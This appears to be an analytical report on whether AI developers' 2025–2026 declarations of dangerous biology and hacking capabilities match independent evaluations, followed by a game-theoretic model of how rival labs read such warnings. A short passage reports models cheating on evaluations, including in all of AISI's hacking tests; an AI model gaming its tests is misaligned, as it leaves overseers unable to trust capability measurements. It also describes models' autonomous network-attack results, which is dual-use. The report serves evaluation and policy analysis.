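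Anthropic made the first declaration in May, for Claude Opus 4. A competitor's undeclared model, o3, had already scored about twice as high as the experts in an April virology ranking. Opus 4 came out too late to be included and might have scored higher than o3, but the announcement did not mean that only Anthropic had a model this good at virology.

OpenAI's declarations that summer don't fit the ranking much better. Overall, o3 did about as well on biology tests as ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking, even though OpenAI had made declarations only about the other two.

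The VCT measures only one skill, and it deliberately leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A trial like Anthropic's, in which people planned how to acquire a weapon, could rank the models differently.

By 2026, beating the experts no longer distinguished developers from one another. All three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the small and cheap ones, passed the 31% mark that OpenAI uses for a strong expert. SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.8%. With 322 questions, the margin of error at these scores is about five percentage points, so the difference could be chance. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) listed both Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52% on the questions without pictures, tied for third among 13 models. The experts scored 21.1% on those questions.

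### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex first among the earlier models that the company had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI dated its first such rating to February 2026 without naming the model, but given this list, it was almost certainly GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was at least as good at hacking as GPT-5.3-Codex. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models over time on 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* names the two together as the most capable models of their period.

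In a longer test called The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, more than GPT-5.3-Codex or its successor, GPT-5.4. Only OpenAI made a declaration, because its framework has a High tier for hacking and Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment rules didn't cover hacking.

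### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial part.

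OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The Mythos Preview that AISI had tested was an early version. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says this is the version Anthropic's partners received in April. Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI was getting similar results therefore fits the early version much better than the one Anthropic had announced.

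With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would still show a gap as large as six against three in roughly a quarter of comparisons. AISI's short tasks had become too easy to separate the two models. Only six of the tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth after AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

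Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single scale and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). These ranges are wide, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Many of the scores came from the developers' own reports, so the scale is only partly independent.

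Most of those tests measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at this. It was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding new flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving partners free use of the model, so people were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. When searching for new flaws, Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

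### How long Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted

Whether the declarations match independent results depends on the test. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, gives a model complete attacks to plan and carry out. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular in June that scores from different developers were comparable.

| Model | Date of announcement or release | The Last Ones, completed attempts | CyScenarioBench, average success |
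|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | 3 of 10 (early version), 6 of 10 (newer version) | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3 of 10 in May, 2 of 10 in July | About 25% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | – | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 7 of 10 | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 1 of 10 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | – | 59% |

On The Last Ones, OpenAI had caught up with Mythos Preview by July, three months after Anthropic's announcement. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview but not the newer Mythos 5. OpenAI moved ahead on that test only with Astra, five months after the announcement. Both periods are shorter than the six-month lead some commentators reported in April.

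The outside testers also disagreed about how much OpenAI had improved between GPT-5.5 and Sol. AISI saw a large change on The Last Ones, where GPT-5.5 completed two attacks and Sol completed seven. It saw a smaller change on its expert tasks, where the score rose from 85% to 95%, with margins of error of 10 to 12 points. AISI also tried both models on a similar network with antivirus software on every machine. Neither finished, but Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in only one. Irregular judged Sol to be "on-par or slightly stronger" than GPT-5.5.

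The gap with China was larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is strong at front-end coding, but a joint assessment by the UK's AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that it was well behind at hacking. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, which has 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, the best models gained full control in an average of 20 cases and K3 in none.

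K3's average on The Last Ones was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. That gap fits AISI's separate estimate that the best models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind the leading models. AISI warned that the estimate doesn't predict how soon such models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

### GPT-6 Astra

Outside tests support OpenAI's claim that Astra was a large advance in hacking. FrontierCyber, the hardest of the three challenge sets in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, uses current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, so a model may have to discover a new flaw to solve a challenge. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. On the challenges that Irregular rated easy, Astra's success rate was 63% and Sol's was 14%. On the hard ones, the rates were 39% and 17%. Neither model solved any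 in the top category, "Elite".

Irregular didn't test any rival's model for this assessment. The best available comparison is on CyScenarioBench, where Astra scored 59% and Anthropic had reported 36.7% for Mythos 5 in June. The test had changed slightly, with ten scenarios in September and eleven in July, but Sol's score was almost the same (27% and 28%), so the change probably doesn't explain the 22-point gap. Astra was therefore probably the best publicly known model at this kind of attack when OpenAI declared it Critical.

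The outside results less clearly support OpenAI's Critical rating itself. OpenAI's definition requires success against well-protected systems, and Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In one of its examples, Astra broke into a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that normally keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The most important evidence for the rating, the working attacks on hardened software, came from OpenAI's own experts.

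How long Astra kept this lead is unknown. The UK AI Security Institute's list of posts up to late November includes none that ranks Astra's hacking ability against its rivals'. Its September post about Astra covers how often, in simulations, the model attacks systems without permission.

### General capability

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general ability. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's position on the index to its expected score. Easy tests distinguish between weak models and hard tests between strong ones, so the index can compare models from different years even if they took few of the same tests. Only differences between index values are meaningful.

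These differences are often small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani. That is a rise of about a point a month. Anthropic's lead therefore equaled perhaps a month of progress, and it could easily have been noise.

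It was also the first time an Anthropic model had led the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Anthropic therefore didn't lead in general ability when it made its declaration about Opus 4 in May 2025. It also didn't lead the index when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, though such an index is slow to reflect a model that few people can use.

OpenAI's Critical declaration matches the independent tests better. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 on Epoch AI's index, so it led in general ability as well as in hacking. It held the record for about ten weeks, until Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. A week later, Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index.

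A company can lead in one domain without leading overall because an index covers many skills. Suppose hacking makes up a tenth of a simple average, and one model is 30 points ahead at hacking but 3 points behind at everything else. (These numbers are invented.) The two models come out almost exactly level. Real scores show a similar pattern:

- Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, even though the Pro version of GPT-5.5 was only a point behind on the general index.
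- Astra doubled Sol's score on CyScenarioBench, but SecureBio found it about level with Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and lower on another biology test (61.6% against 67.6%).

Cheating by models is making outside measurements harder to interpret. METR (2026) estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either number reliable. The UK AI Security Institute has also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

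### Declarations and outside leaders

The table includes the restricted release of Mythos Preview, though it wasn't strictly a declaration.

| Announcement | Leader in that domain on outside tests | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3, May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, as of a month earlier | Probably not |
| ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking, High in biology, July and August 2025 | OpenAI's undeclared o3 was about as good | Partly, since o3 came from the same company |
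| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, alert for CBRN weapons, August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, level on short tasks and ahead on The Last Ones | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, restricted release, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, by comparing separate reports | Probably |

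Excluding Deep Think leaves five cases, of which two match reasonably well. Someone who picked Anthropic, OpenAI or Google at random each time would get at least two right about 54% of the time, so this record is no better than guessing. Counting the partial match as a success raises the total to three, which a random guesser would equal or beat about 21% of the time.

The two declarations that matched independent tests were also the only two in which the company held back a product or paused some of its work, and described real flaws that its model had found. Such flaws are hard to fake. But both declarations concerned hacking, where outside tests are better than in biology. Even in a simple race between two developers, it would take about 50 declarations to tell with reasonable confidence whether the declaring company is ahead two thirds of the time or only half the time.

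## A formal model of a warning that rivals also read

Rivals have to react to each declaration long before there are 50 to study. In November 2026, Ding, a finance researcher at Renmin University of China, modeled what a rival should infer from a single warning when the sender knows the rival will read it. The earlier example with developers A and B assumed how often A would make a declaration when it was ahead or behind, whereas in Ding's model A decides whether to make one, taking B's reaction into account.

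A lab that publicly warns defenders also informs its competitor. Defenders, such as the people who maintain vulnerable software, use the warning to make an accident less likely. The competitor uses it to judge whether it is falling behind, and may respond by speeding up its own research, which is called pursuit here.

### Who knows what, and what they want

Lab A has finished testing a model, and it privately knows three things:

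- whether the tests produced evidence of a dangerous capability that others could verify
- whether its research is advanced, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone but a rival could still catch up
- how much it would cost to report the danger, for example to have the finding validated and remove details that would help attackers.

Advanced labs are more likely to have evidence of a hazard, but less advanced labs sometimes have it too. Only a lab with evidence can publish a warning, though it can also stay silent, which makes this a case of verifiable disclosure. The warning proves the hazard is real but contains no general test scores, so the rival has to guess how advanced the sender is.

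Lab B sees either a warning or silence, then keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. A warning gives B a reason to hold back, because it confirms a hazard that makes rushing riskier, and an accident would hurt B too. It also gives B a reason to hurry, because it suggests that A is advanced, which makes catching up worth more. Suppose accelerating gains B 10 if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, B loses 2 by accelerating, plus another 2 in expected accident losses once it knows about the hazard. After a warning, B will accelerate only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that A is advanced.

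A benefits from warning because warned defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would also hurt A. It might also get publicity or a subsidy. But it bears the reporting cost, and it loses if B accelerates. An advanced lab loses more from this because it has a lead to protect.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a lab is advanced, given that it has evidence of a hazard | 0.6 |
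| u | How likely the rival must think it is that the sender is advanced before accelerating pays | 0.4 |
| b | The sender's reward for warning | 2.8, then 4.2 |
| K_H | Loss from pursuit for an advanced sender | 4 |
| K_L | Loss from pursuit for a less advanced sender | 2 |
| C | Upper limit of the reporting cost, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to C | 10 |

All these values are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

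### Why rivals pursue only some warnings

Suppose 1,000 labs have evidence of a hazard, 600 of them are advanced, and the reward for warning is 2.8. If rivals never reacted, every lab with a reporting cost below 2.8 would warn. That is 28% of the advanced labs and 28% of the others, so 60% of the warnings would come from advanced labs. Accelerating is worthwhile for rivals once that share reaches 40%, so they would start to react.

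Now suppose rivals accelerated after every warning. An advanced lab would lose 4 and gain 2.8 by warning, so no advanced lab would warn. Some less advanced labs would still warn, since they would lose only 2. But then every warning would come from a lab that wasn't worth chasing, and rivals would stop accelerating.

The stable outcome is in between, where rivals pursue some warnings and 40% of warnings come from advanced labs. If x is the probability of pursuit, an advanced lab warns when its reporting cost is below b − 4x, and a less advanced lab when its cost is below b − 2x. Dividing by 10 gives the share of each kind that warns. The share of warnings that come from advanced labs is therefore

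0.6(b − 4x) / [0.6(b − 4x) + 0.4(b − 2x)].

Setting this equal to 0.4 and solving gives x = b / 5.6. Ding calculates the 5.6, which is the critical reward at which pursuit becomes certain, from a general formula:

K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 4 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2) / 0.2 = 5.6.

With a reward of 2.8, rivals pursue after half of warnings. Advanced labs warn if reporting costs them less than 0.8, which is true of 8% of them. Less advanced labs warn if it costs them less than 1.8, which is true of 18%. Advanced labs therefore issue 48 of the 120 warnings, which is the required 40%, and less advanced labs issue the other 72.

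A 50% probability that a rival accelerates can describe the sender's uncertainty about the rival's spare computing power and other costs, which the sender can't see. The rival need not be choosing at random, which may seem odd for a company. In a version of the model where rivals have different costs, each rival makes a definite choice, and the main results are similar.

### Why leaders stay silent more often

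In the example, among labs with evidence of a hazard, 92% of advanced labs and 82% of less advanced labs say nothing. If an advanced lab and a less advanced lab had the same evidence and the same reporting cost of 1.5, it's possible that only the less advanced one would warn. Advanced labs make up 60% of the labs with evidence but 40% of those that warn. Ding concludes that a rival should fully believe the warning about the hazard but discount what it implies about progress.

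A warning is still a sign of progress. Suppose that a fifth of all labs have evidence of a hazard and that only 10% of the labs without it are advanced, as in Ding's own illustration. Before hearing anything, the rival should put the chance that A is advanced at 20%. A warning doubles it to 40%, while silence leaves it just under 20% because most silent labs have nothing to report.

Other work on research races also predicts that companies with something to lose will stay silent. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model firms that make private breakthroughs on the way to a final product, and find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing those breakthroughs. In the drug industry, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* reports that a firm becomes 13% less likely to publish its clinical trial results after regulators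 approve a competitor's drug. This is some evidence that competition affects disclosure, but a drug trial reveals how good a product is, so a firm may keep quiet because the results were poor.

### What a larger reward does

Suppose a government or a foundation wants more warnings and raises the reward from 2.8 to 4.2. Then 12% of advanced labs and 27% of less advanced labs warn, so the total rises by half, from 120 to 180. But pursuit follows 75% of warnings instead of 50%, so the number of warnings that lead to pursuit more than doubles, from 60 to 135.

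The rival's belief that a warning comes from an advanced lab stays at 0.4. If rivals had kept pursuing only half of the warnings, the higher reward would have led many previously silent advanced labs to issue warnings, and 51% of all warnings would have come from advanced labs. Every warning would then have been worth pursuing. Rivals therefore pursue more often, which deters just enough advanced labs from issuing warnings to bring their share back to 40%.

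So someone who judged the subsidy by the published warnings would see more warnings, all accurate, from the same mix of labs. Only rivals' behavior would reveal the extra racing. The belief stays exactly constant only if all rivals have the same threshold. If their costs differ, the belief rises slightly with the reward, but less than it would if rivals didn't react.

### Whether warnings reduce accidents

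More pursuit isn't necessarily bad if the warnings prevent enough accidents. In Ding's illustration, defenders who receive a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that accelerates adds 4. The sender would lose 25 in an accident, so reducing the risk by 3 points is worth 0.75 to it. That is the whole reward if there is no publicity or subsidy. Combining these figures with the worked example gives, for 1,000 labs with evidence of a hazard:

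| Reward for warning | Advanced labs that warn | Less advanced labs that warn | Warnings | Warnings that lead to pursuit | Expected change in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (safety benefit only) | 2% | 5% | 32 | 4 | −0.8 |
| 2.1 | 6% | 13.5% | 90 | 34 | −1.35 |
| 2.8 | 8% | 18% | 120 | 60 | −1.2 |
| 4.2 | 12% | 27% | 180 | 135 | 0 |
| 5.6 | 16% | 36% | 240 | 240 | +2.4 |

A moderate subsidy helps because without one, a lab ignores the harm an accident would do to everyone else and warns too rarely. Above a subsidy of 2.1, the additional pursuit starts to outweigh the benefit of additional warnings, and above 4.2, the warnings do more harm than good.

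Ding also proves a result that doesn't depend on these numbers. If the only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings always reduce that risk overall. An accident harms the sender whoever causes it, but the sender has to pay for the report and might lose its lead by warning. If it still chooses to warn, it must expect defenders to remove more risk than its rival will add.

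This guarantee is hard to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. A warning about an AI model's hacking ability can also attract customers, and that benefit counts as an outside reward in the formal model. A company might then issue a warning that helps its business but raises the risk of an accident. The guarantee also fails if the warning mainly protects the sender's own users while a faster rival endangers other people.

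There may also be no warnings at all if the reward is no more than a less advanced lab's loss from pursuit, which is 2 in the example. Every lab might then stay silent because it expects a rival to treat any warning as a sign of great progress. This could happen in the first row of the table. Ding argues that this silence would be unstable. Less advanced labs have more to gain by breaking it, so a rival that received a surprise warning should attribute it to one of them and carry on as planned.

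### A confidential channel

Suppose labs can also report to defenders in confidence, without rivals finding out. Such a report reaches fewer defenders, so its reward is slightly lower, say 2.4 instead of 2.8. The advanced labs would not all keep using this channel. If they did, only less advanced labs would warn in public, and rivals would have no reason to pursue public warnings. The advanced labs would then go back to warning in public for the higher reward.

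In equilibrium, rivals pursue public warnings just often enough that advanced labs are indifferent between the public and confidential channels. Going public gains an advanced lab an extra 0.4 but loses it 4 if rivals pursue, so the probability of pursuit must be 10%, down from 50% without the confidential channel.

With a confidential channel, the same 1,000 labs issue 173 public warnings, about 17 of which lead to pursuit, and file 75 confidential reports. Total reporting rises from 120 to 248. The less advanced labs still report only in public, but more of them do so because they have less pursuit to fear. Advanced labs still make 40% of the public warnings, so someone reading only those would again see no sign that anything had changed. In Ding's own illustration, adding a confidential channel reduces accidents more than six times as much as public warnings alone do.

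Two papers make similar proposals. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) recommends that developers tell government AI safety institutes about early versions of dangerous capabilities as soon as internal tests find them, before releasing the model. The institutes would protect the information, classifying it if necessary, and exchange it with their counterparts abroad. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers models that companies use for their own research. It raises the concern that if a company revealed it was moving much more computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel forced to speed up. It suggests publishing only summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

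These proposals would route reports through governments or outside evaluators, whereas in Ding's model the defenders receive the report directly. If an institute kept a finding secret even from the people who could fix the problem, it would prevent pursuit but not many accidents. Ding also assumes that nothing leaks, which is optimistic if several governments share the information.

### When news of progress deters a rival

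Many economists have assumed that rivals react the opposite way, so a company announces a breakthrough to make them give up. Ding contrasts the model with two such papers from 2026. Kocourek and Kováč study when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing, and Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the sender has a wider lead. In both papers, a company may want its rivals to know how well it is doing.

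*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), an earlier version, explains why either reaction is possible. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each chooses how much effort to put into research. When one firm makes its first breakthrough, a rival that hasn't made any works less hard, because its chance of winning has fallen. A rival that has already made one works harder, because the two are now level and the next breakthrough decides the race. If future profits count as much as present ones, solving Kocourek's equations shows that the rival that is behind cuts its effort by about 30%, while the rival that is level raises its effort by about 75%.

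In Kocourek's model, a firm can't see which kind of rival it faces, so whether it reveals a breakthrough depends on how hard the research is. If breakthroughs take a long time, the rival has probably not made one yet, and the firm reveals its own at once to discourage the rival. If breakthroughs come easily, the rival will soon catch up anyway, so the firm keeps quiet. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would like someone to reveal but prefers to wait for the other to do it. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) has the related result that firms announce an early-stage success if it comes early enough in the race and suppress it otherwise.

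In Ding's model, whether news of a sender's progress encourages or deters a rival depends on whether accelerating is worth more to the rival when the sender is advanced or when it isn't. In the worked example, the rival can still catch an advanced sender, so accelerating is worth 10 against an advanced sender and 0 against a less advanced one, and news of progress encourages pursuit. If the lead is too large to overcome, accelerating might be worth only 1 against an advanced sender and 6 against a less advanced one. News of progress would then make the rival less willing to accelerate, and advanced labs would gain the most from announcing it.

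Even when a rival can catch up, it will pursue only if the news outweighs the confirmed hazard, which requires q to be greater than u. In the worked example, if only 30% of labs with evidence of a hazard were advanced, a warning could never raise the rival's belief to 40%, and nobody would accelerate.

Drug research offers a test of this condition. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, examined what companies did after a competitor disclosed that it had started an early clinical trial in the same field. They invested less if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak, as one would expect if strong competitors are harder to catch.

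The conditions under which rivals chase the leader seem more realistic for the top AI companies, where recent leads have been short. A company a few months behind has good reason to think it can catch up. A patent race also ends when one firm wins, whereas an AI company that loses one round can sell a better model a few months later. But a developer a year or more behind might decide it can't catch up and specialize instead, so the same declaration could speed up one rival and discourage another.

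A declaration can encourage even a distant rival by showing that something is possible. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model by Choi in which nobody knows how hard the first stage of a project is. When one firm succeeds, the other learns that the stage is probably easier than it had feared. In Ding's model, by contrast, the rival cares only about how far the sender has got and learns nothing about its own chances.

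### Information in technology races

All these models concern companies that choose what to reveal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead ask whether a race becomes safer when competitors can see each other's abilities, regardless of who reveals them. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. If the winner has skimped on safety, a disaster may harm both states.

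States that learn there is a large gap between them cut fewer corners, because the leader's position is secure and the laggard has little hope of winning, but states that learn they are close cut more corners to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, the paper's term for how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. In one set of calculations with states that strongly dislike losing to each other, public information was more dangerous than private information when decisiveness was above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1, on a scale where abilities range from 0 to 1.44, gives a 65% chance of winning.

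In the extreme case, the slightest lead guarantees victory. Suppose also that losing to the rival is 90% as bad as a disaster. A leader that knows it is ahead by 0.9 can then be completely safe, but one that knows it is ahead by only 0.09 accepts a 90% chance of disaster to stay in front.

When states know their own abilities but not each other's, the strongest ones choose the most safety, since they expect to win anyway. But safety falls if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, because each state then gives up some of its chance of winning to be cautious, while its rival shares the benefit. This second case is closer to AI, where the company in second place also runs and sells its models.

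Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Abilities are secret** | South Africa built nuclear weapons quietly from 1971 without setting off a race | The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile program, and the United States responded with a large buildup |
| **Abilities are public** | Sputnik's launch in 1957 started the space race | Most states without nuclear weapons accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty and don't try to catch up |

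The missile case is the most relevant to unsupported declarations. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965, the United States had built more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have pursued such a risky strategy if the Soviets had proved they were really ahead.

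That is speculative. Sputnik was a real demonstration, it happened in the same month as the boast, and the United States sped up in response to both. It's hard to tell from these two cases whether a demonstration discourages a rival more than a boast does. The four cases also don't test the theory, since the authors picked them to illustrate it.

So far, small leads in AI haven't been very decisive, since several companies have kept selling competitive models even as the leader changed. By this theory, openness about capabilities should make the race safer. But the effect depends on how decisive the companies believe a lead to be. If they expect the first one to automate AI research to win outright, they may behave as if decisiveness were high, and announcing that two of them were level would be dangerous.

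A declaration can also reveal that a company has stopped, which Ding's model doesn't cover. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Racing to Ruin*, two firms decide when to stop developing a technology that could destroy them both. If each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, both keep going for longer and the risk of ruin rises. The follow-up *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay between when AI firms build something internally and when outsiders can observe it. Prompt announcements of a pause, such as OpenAI's in August 2026, might reduce risk by shortening such delays. But stopping in *Racing to Ruin* is permanent, and a two-week pause gives a rival much less reason to relax.

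### How well the assumptions fit real declarations

Ding leaves test scores out of the warning to isolate what a rival can infer from the warning alone. Real declarations usually include scores. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos before releasing it. If the scores revealed exactly how advanced the sender was, rivals would pursue all warnings from advanced labs and no others. In the worked example, with a reward of 2.8, no advanced labs and 28% of less advanced labs would warn. With a reward of 4.2, 2% of advanced labs and 42% of less advanced labs would warn.

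So publishing scores should make leaders even more reluctant to speak. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI probably had the best hacking models when they made their most detailed announcements. Their reward for warning may have been large, either because they cared about the danger or because they wanted the publicity. They may also have thought that rivals would soon learn about their progress anyway, so staying silent would protect little. Or they may have expected to lose less from pursuit than Ding assumes.

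Since developers know little about their rivals' unreleased models, a leading lab may also be unsure whether it is ahead. If more and less advanced labs expect to lose about the same amount from being pursued by rivals, leaders have no special reason to stay silent, and a rival shouldn't discount their warnings.

**Compulsory disclosure.** The selection disappears if every lab has to report. All 1,000 labs in the example would then publish their evidence, and 60% of the reports would come from advanced labs. That is above the rival's threshold of 40%, so the rival would pursue after every report. With Ding's accident figures, defenders would prevent 30 accidents and pursuit would cause 40, so the rule would add 10 accidents overall. If the reports reached the defenders equally well but stayed confidential, there would be 30 fewer accidents and no pursuit. The comparison depends heavily on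 the invented figures. If defenders cut the risk by 5 points instead of 3, compulsory public reports would prevent 10 more accidents than they caused.

In practice, declarations are partly compulsory. Companies promise in their safety frameworks to publish reports on major releases, and some laws now require reports too. Companies are therefore most likely to withhold information strategically about unreleased models, or by delaying reports and leaving out detail. A reporting rule that covers only completed tests might also encourage companies to run fewer tests.

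The model fits warnings about hacking better than the biology ratings of 2025. Others can verify a software flaw, and the software's maintainers can fix it. OpenAI and Anthropic said only that they could not rule out a dangerous biological capability, which gave outsiders no specific flaw to patch. Most of the protection came from the companies' own filters, which would have worked without a public announcement.

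Finally, Ding assumes that a rival has a planned pace and can choose to go faster. Companies that already use nearly all their chips and staff may have little room to accelerate. Identifying pursuit would require knowing what a rival had planned before the warning and whether it then moved a training run or a launch forward. Ding adds that giving defenders more access to an existing model shouldn't count as pursuit, because it needn't involve faster research.

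## How rival developers responded

On the public evidence, no AI company clearly sped up because a rival had declared that a model crossed a capability threshold. That evidence is limited to dates, previously announced plans and the reasons companies give, because outsiders rarely see the internal schedules that would show a change of pace. Anthropic did respond to GPT-6 Astra, but mainly once customers could buy it.

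| Event | What a rival did | Kind of move | Time after the event | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, May 22, 2025 | OpenAI warned that High models were coming in biology | Statement | 27 days | OpenAI's own forecasts |
| | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High | Safety | 56 days | OpenAI's own tests and framework |
| | Google reported an alert for Deep Think | Safety | 71 days | Google's own tests |
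| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing" | Statement | Two weeks | The announcement |
| | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | Product | About two weeks | Already in development |
| | OpenAI expanded trusted access for cybersecurity | Safety and product | Soon after | Unclear |
| Astra "cannot rule out" notice, August 7, 2026 | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and cut a price | Product | 25 days | Unclear, perhaps Astra's expected launch |
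| Astra's release, September 3, 2026 | Dario Amodei called for slower progress | Statement | 9 days | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face break-in |
| | Anthropic considered launching another model | Product | About two weeks | Astra's sales |
| | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Product | 67 days | Competition with Astra |

### After Claude Opus 4

OpenAI issued its first High rating eight weeks after Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement, but it had been preparing for such a rating before Opus 4 came out, so the short gap doesn't necessarily mean it was imitating Anthropic. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks, but that its systems would "soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". Models from several companies were getting better at biology at about the same time, so their developers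 faced the same decision within a few months of each other.

Anthropic may still have influenced how OpenAI rated models when it was unsure whether they had crossed a threshold. In April, OpenAI treated o3 as below the threshold despite its uncertainty. Anthropic then took a more cautious approach with Opus 4, and in July OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent. This sequence suggests influence, but OpenAI gave its own reasons for the July rating.

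There is better evidence that the companies copy each other's procedures. In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and credits Meta's framework as an influence on its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI published both footnotes before any of these declarations, so a company can evidently learn from a rival's safety rules before the rival applies them to a model.

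Google probably issued its alerts because its models were nearing the thresholds at about the same time as its competitors' models, rather than to imitate their announcements. Its framework had included early-warning tests since 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off a cybersecurity alert before Deep Think did. Google also announced in November that Deep Think was below the critical level for biological and other weapons after all, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to match its competitors' claims.

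### After Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. That is too little time to develop a frontier model, so the announcement can't explain GPT-5.5's capabilities. It could have affected the launch date, but as Ding points out, public records can't establish whether it did.

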